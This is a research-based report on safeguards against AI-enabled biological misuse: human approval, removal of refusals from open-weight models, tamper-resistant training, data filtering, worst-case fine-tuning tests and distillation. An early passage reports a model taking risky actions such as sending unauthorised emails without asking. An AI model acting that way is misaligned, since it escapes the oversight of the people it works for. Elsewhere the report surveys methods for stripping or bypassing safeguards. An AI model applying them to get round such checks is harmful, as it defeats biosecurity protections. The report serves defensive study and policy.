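A person can also approve certain steps before an agent takes them. This makes most sense for physical steps, such as ordering materials or starting an experiment, because they often can't be undone and are usually much rarer than steps on a computer. Someone asked to approve every file an agent opens would soon start approving requests without reading them.

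None of these studies measured how much harm human approval prevents. SafeScientist supports requiring approval indirectly, by showing that an automated monitor still let through many unsafe tool calls. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without asking, such as sending unauthorised emails. Instructions reduced this behaviour in coding but not in graphical interfaces, which suggests that a laboratory shouldn't rely on telling the agent to ask first. The equipment or ordering system itself should block the action until a person approves it.

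It also matters who approves the agent's actions. The scientist using the agent may be the best person to notice when it is about to make a mistake. But if that scientist is misusing the agent, their approval provides no protection, and someone else, such as the institution's biosafety officer, has to make the decision.

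## Models whose safeguards can be removed

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer avoids the developer's classifiers, account monitoring and access rules. The download includes the model's trained refusals, but anyone with the parameters can remove them through further training. This is easy partly because safety training tends to change a model only shallowly. One skilled person can publish the altered model for everyone else, and the developer cannot recall existing copies.

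According to the published summary of Davies's talk on the UK AI Security Institute's tests, open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Davies measured difficulty by how long an attack took his team. If the figure of 15 uses the same measure, an attack that takes five hours on a closed model would take 20 minutes on an open one. This may understate the difference, because a developer can block a jailbreak of a hosted model after discovering it, while an altered copy of an open model keeps working.

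### The safety gap

Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, measured how much open-weight models' safeguards hold back. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model as released and the same model without its safeguards. A model has to be both willing and able to help, so they multiply two measures:

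$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{compliance} \times \text{accuracy}$$

Compliance is the share of dangerous requests that the model answers. For biology, these requests came from a set of 283 questions. Accuracy is the model's score on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of fairly harmless knowledge related to dangerous biology. The researchers used this test as a stand-in because a public set of dangerous questions with correct answers would itself be a hazard.

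The tests covered Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. Accuracy in the Llama family rose with size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Removing them did greatly increase compliance with dangerous requests. Most of the original models answered fewer than 5% of these requests, while models without safeguards answered up to 95%.

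With safeguards on, at 5% compliance, the smallest and largest Llama models would both score below 0.05 and look about equally safe. With safeguards removed, at 95% compliance, the smallest would score 0.52 and the largest 0.81. Removing the safeguards would therefore raise the score by about 0.5 for the smallest model and nearly 0.8 for the largest. A developer who tests only the released version of an open-weight model would miss this difference.

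The measure probably understates how fast the gap grows, because random guessing would get a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right. If the models guessed on every question they couldn't answer, the smallest Llama could answer about 40% of the questions and the largest about 80%, so the gap doubles instead of growing by about half. But the measure may overstate the danger at every size, since a model that does well on harmless questions may do worse on dangerous ones.

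One method of removing safeguards lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Another method hardly affected quality, so an attacker can make a model compliant without necessarily making it less capable. The study covered only two families of models, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist removal.

### Training meant to survive tampering

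Tamper-resistant training is an attempt to build such safeguards. It resembles adversarial training, except that the simulated attacker changes the model's parameters instead of the wording of a request. A typical objective is:

$$\min_\theta \; E_{a \in A}\big[L_{\text{harm}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda \, L_{\text{use}}(\theta)$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, a is one alteration from a set A, and a(θ) is the altered model. The first loss is high if the altered model gives dangerous help. The second is high if the unaltered model does ordinary work badly, and λ is the weight given to this second loss. As with jailbreaks, the developer can train only against the alterations it has thought to include in A.

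In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report that attackers could consistently undo the effects of existing methods within several hundred steps of further training (updates to the model's parameters), and often far fewer. One prominent method also made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues think these methods fail because training a finished model rarely changes its knowledge deeply, so a little more training brings the knowledge back.

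Some defences also fail against attacks that their designers didn't consider. Most are meant to withstand further training, but Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried two simple, well-known attacks that involve no further training. Success rates against the defended models rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the test. An added defence in the same paper lowered the success rates by only 10–20%. *TamperBench* (2026) lets developers test models more systematically with a common set of nine tampering attacks, which its creators ran on 21 open-weight models.

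### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep a model from learning dangerous material. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first searched the text for a list of terms associated with dangerous biology. The strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. For the later part of training, a more lenient version used a classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

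The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge about dangerous biology, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model couldn't compare the options, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

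The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training withstood. Even harmless further training quickly disabled circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's internal states when it starts to give a harmful answer, but it did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked.

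Ten thousand training steps is still a small obstacle for someone with the right data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that the computing needed to reverse this safeguard would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be harder to obtain. WMDP, which includes the biology text they used for their attacks, cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous text would probably be harder to assemble.

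A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues saw this when they supplied the relevant passage along with each biology question. Adding circuit breakers helped the filtered models resist this, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both trained a model further and supplied the text. They point out that a model adds less when the text is easy to find, because a person could read it directly.

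Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. It works much less well for general tendencies, such as using toxic language or trying to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data with broadly harmful text filtered out, and found that they weren't consistently harder to tamper with. Filtering is therefore a poor defence against research misconduct, because inventing measurements takes no rare knowledge. A model needs only general knowledge of what measurements look like, which it also needs to do honest statistics.

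### Filtered protein models

Biologists also use specialised AI models, few of which have any safeguards. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found that 95% of the notable frontier language models it examined have safeguards, compared with 1.4% of notable biological models of other kinds. Protein language models, one of these other kinds, learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as a chatbot learns from text, and can help predict how a mutation will affect a protein. They usually have open weights, and because they don't hold conversations, they can't be trained to refuse requests as a chatbot can.

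Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested data filtering on these models. They trained versions of ESM-2, a widely used design, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some versions on all the available proteins and others on data without viral proteins.

Filtering out viral data made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and had little effect on other tasks. The loss was greater for larger models because they have more to learn from viral data. From the smallest model to the largest, predictions of the effects of mutations in viral proteins improved only 36% as much with filtering as without it (plausible range 13–60%). For other proteins, they improved 99% as much.

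However, the protection was uneven. Most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family on which the unfiltered models did best. In the largest model, this was the only family where the researchers could be confident that filtering had worsened mutation predictions. A good average result therefore doesn't show that a filter protects against the viruses that most worry biosecurity experts.

Further training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. The most expensive case took at most 24 × 10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations, or about 20 hours on a single H100 chip, which costs just under $80 at $4 an hour. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. Unlike the text in *Deep Ignorance*, though, most of the relevant protein data is already public, and an attacker wouldn't need to pay experts to write it.

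When the UK AI Security Institute announced the work in October 2026, it called filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable" against further training. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* similarly finds that further training can quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, an article from the Centre for the Governance of AI, concludes that filtering slows or deters adversaries but doesn't block them. The article notes that restoring the knowledge has historically taken time and skill, both of which coding agents could reduce.

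Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models or to the data. In support of data controls, they found that a model trained without a particular family of viruses mostly stayed weak on that family, even when it was trained on other viruses. Data controls would help most with unpublished data, but they would also hinder vaccine designers, who need models that work well on viral proteins.

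### Testing the worst case before release

A developer can also test what an attacker could do with a model before deciding whether to release it. OpenAI did this in August 2025 for gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing power, but not enough to build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, until it refused almost nothing, without any loss of ability. They then trained it to do as well as possible on biology, with access to the web.

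OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" threshold for biological risk. A model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, where it scored one point higher. On tests by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with web access.

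OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered version of gpt-oss-120b had not reached the High threshold, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss-120b on most of the biology tests. The company released both gpt-oss models.

Testing gpt-oss after extra training is much better than measuring how often the released model refuses, because an attacker would use the retrained version. OpenAI also didn't give the rival open models the same training, so it probably underestimated them and overstated how much of an advance gpt-oss was. But the test can show only what OpenAI's researchers achieved in 2025. Someone may later find a better way to train the model, and nobody will be able to withdraw it by then.

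Comparing each release with existing open models also has a weakness. If every new model scores 3 points higher than the best one already available, no single release looks like a large step, but ten of them add up to 30 points. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and say developers should also consider the absolute level of risk.

Their study also includes a less encouraging result on filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the data from several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction. Halving the data still leaves a model plenty to learn from, which may be why O'Brien and colleagues got a much larger effect by removing whole categories of documents.

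### Copying a closed model's abilities

A closed model's abilities can also spread without its safeguards, even if nobody steals its parameters. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually to make a smaller and cheaper version. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but outsiders can do it without permission. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse treats distillation as one of seven areas of harm. The only misuse case in the report that involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos-class models was one of illicit distillation.

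A copy trained on another model's answers doesn't inherit that model's classifiers or account monitoring, because those run on the original developer's systems. It may learn to refuse some requests if the answers include refusals, but whoever trains it can leave the refusals out. If the copy has open weights, its users can remove any refusals that remain.

The original model's safeguards still limit what a copy can learn directly. If Claude never explains a dangerous procedure, the copy can't learn it from Claude's answers. But the copy can learn more general skills from them, such as planning experiments and diagnosing failed ones, and might then apply those skills to dangerous material from elsewhere.

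### How far behind open models are

Safeguards on a closed model can keep a new ability out of reach only until an open-weight model has it. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, estimate that open models have trailed the best closed models in general ability by an average of four months since January 2026. In July, the UK AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

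The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or by accident, so private ones are probably a better guide.

None of these figures is specific to biology, but the gpt-oss study offers a rough comparison. The version OpenAI trained for biology performed about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests, roughly four months after o3's release. Outsiders would have had to repeat that training to get the same performance.

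Closed models have since become much better at biology. In April 2026, SecureBio gave an early version of GPT-5.5 its Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical laboratory work. The model scored 52%, higher than every human expert who had taken the test. If open-weight models are four to ten months behind in biology, they would reach that score between August 2026 and February 2027. By December 2026, the best open-weight models are probably close to that score or have already reached it, while the leading closed models have moved further ahead. A high score doesn't show that a model, open or closed, can guide a novice through real laboratory work.

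Models whose safeguards can be removed limit what any one company's safeguards can achieve. Some of the scientists Anthropic banned had already moved to more permissive models. Strong safeguards can still give people time to prepare, but perhaps only a few months.

### The case for openness

Open-weight models also have large benefits. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient data to a company. A laboratory can adapt one to its field and keep using it if the developer changes its prices or rules. Researchers who can't afford to train a large model can study one in detail. O'Brien and colleagues add that open models spread power more widely, which matters when a few companies otherwise decide which scientists get help. Some biologists have turned to open-weight models when ChatGPT or Claude wouldn't fully help them.

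Safety research depends on open models too. The experiments that traced refusals to the first few words of an answer, and to a single direction inside the model, needed access that outsiders can't get to a closed model unless its developer grants it. Attackers can use these findings, but developers trying to build stronger safeguards can use them too.

Most of these benefits don't depend on a model knowing how to make a pathogen more dangerous. A hospital's records system would work just as well without that knowledge. Developers could therefore release filtered models openly and reserve dual-use knowledge for vetted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could do this by giving its hosted model access to a restricted database only when a trusted user is asking. Maiwald and colleagues describe another method, in which developers confine the dangerous knowledge to a small part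 of the model during training and remove that part from the public version.

Either approach would leave some virologists dependent on a company's approval, and further training could still restore what the developer left out. The protection would be strongest for knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere and weakest for protein sequences that anyone can download.
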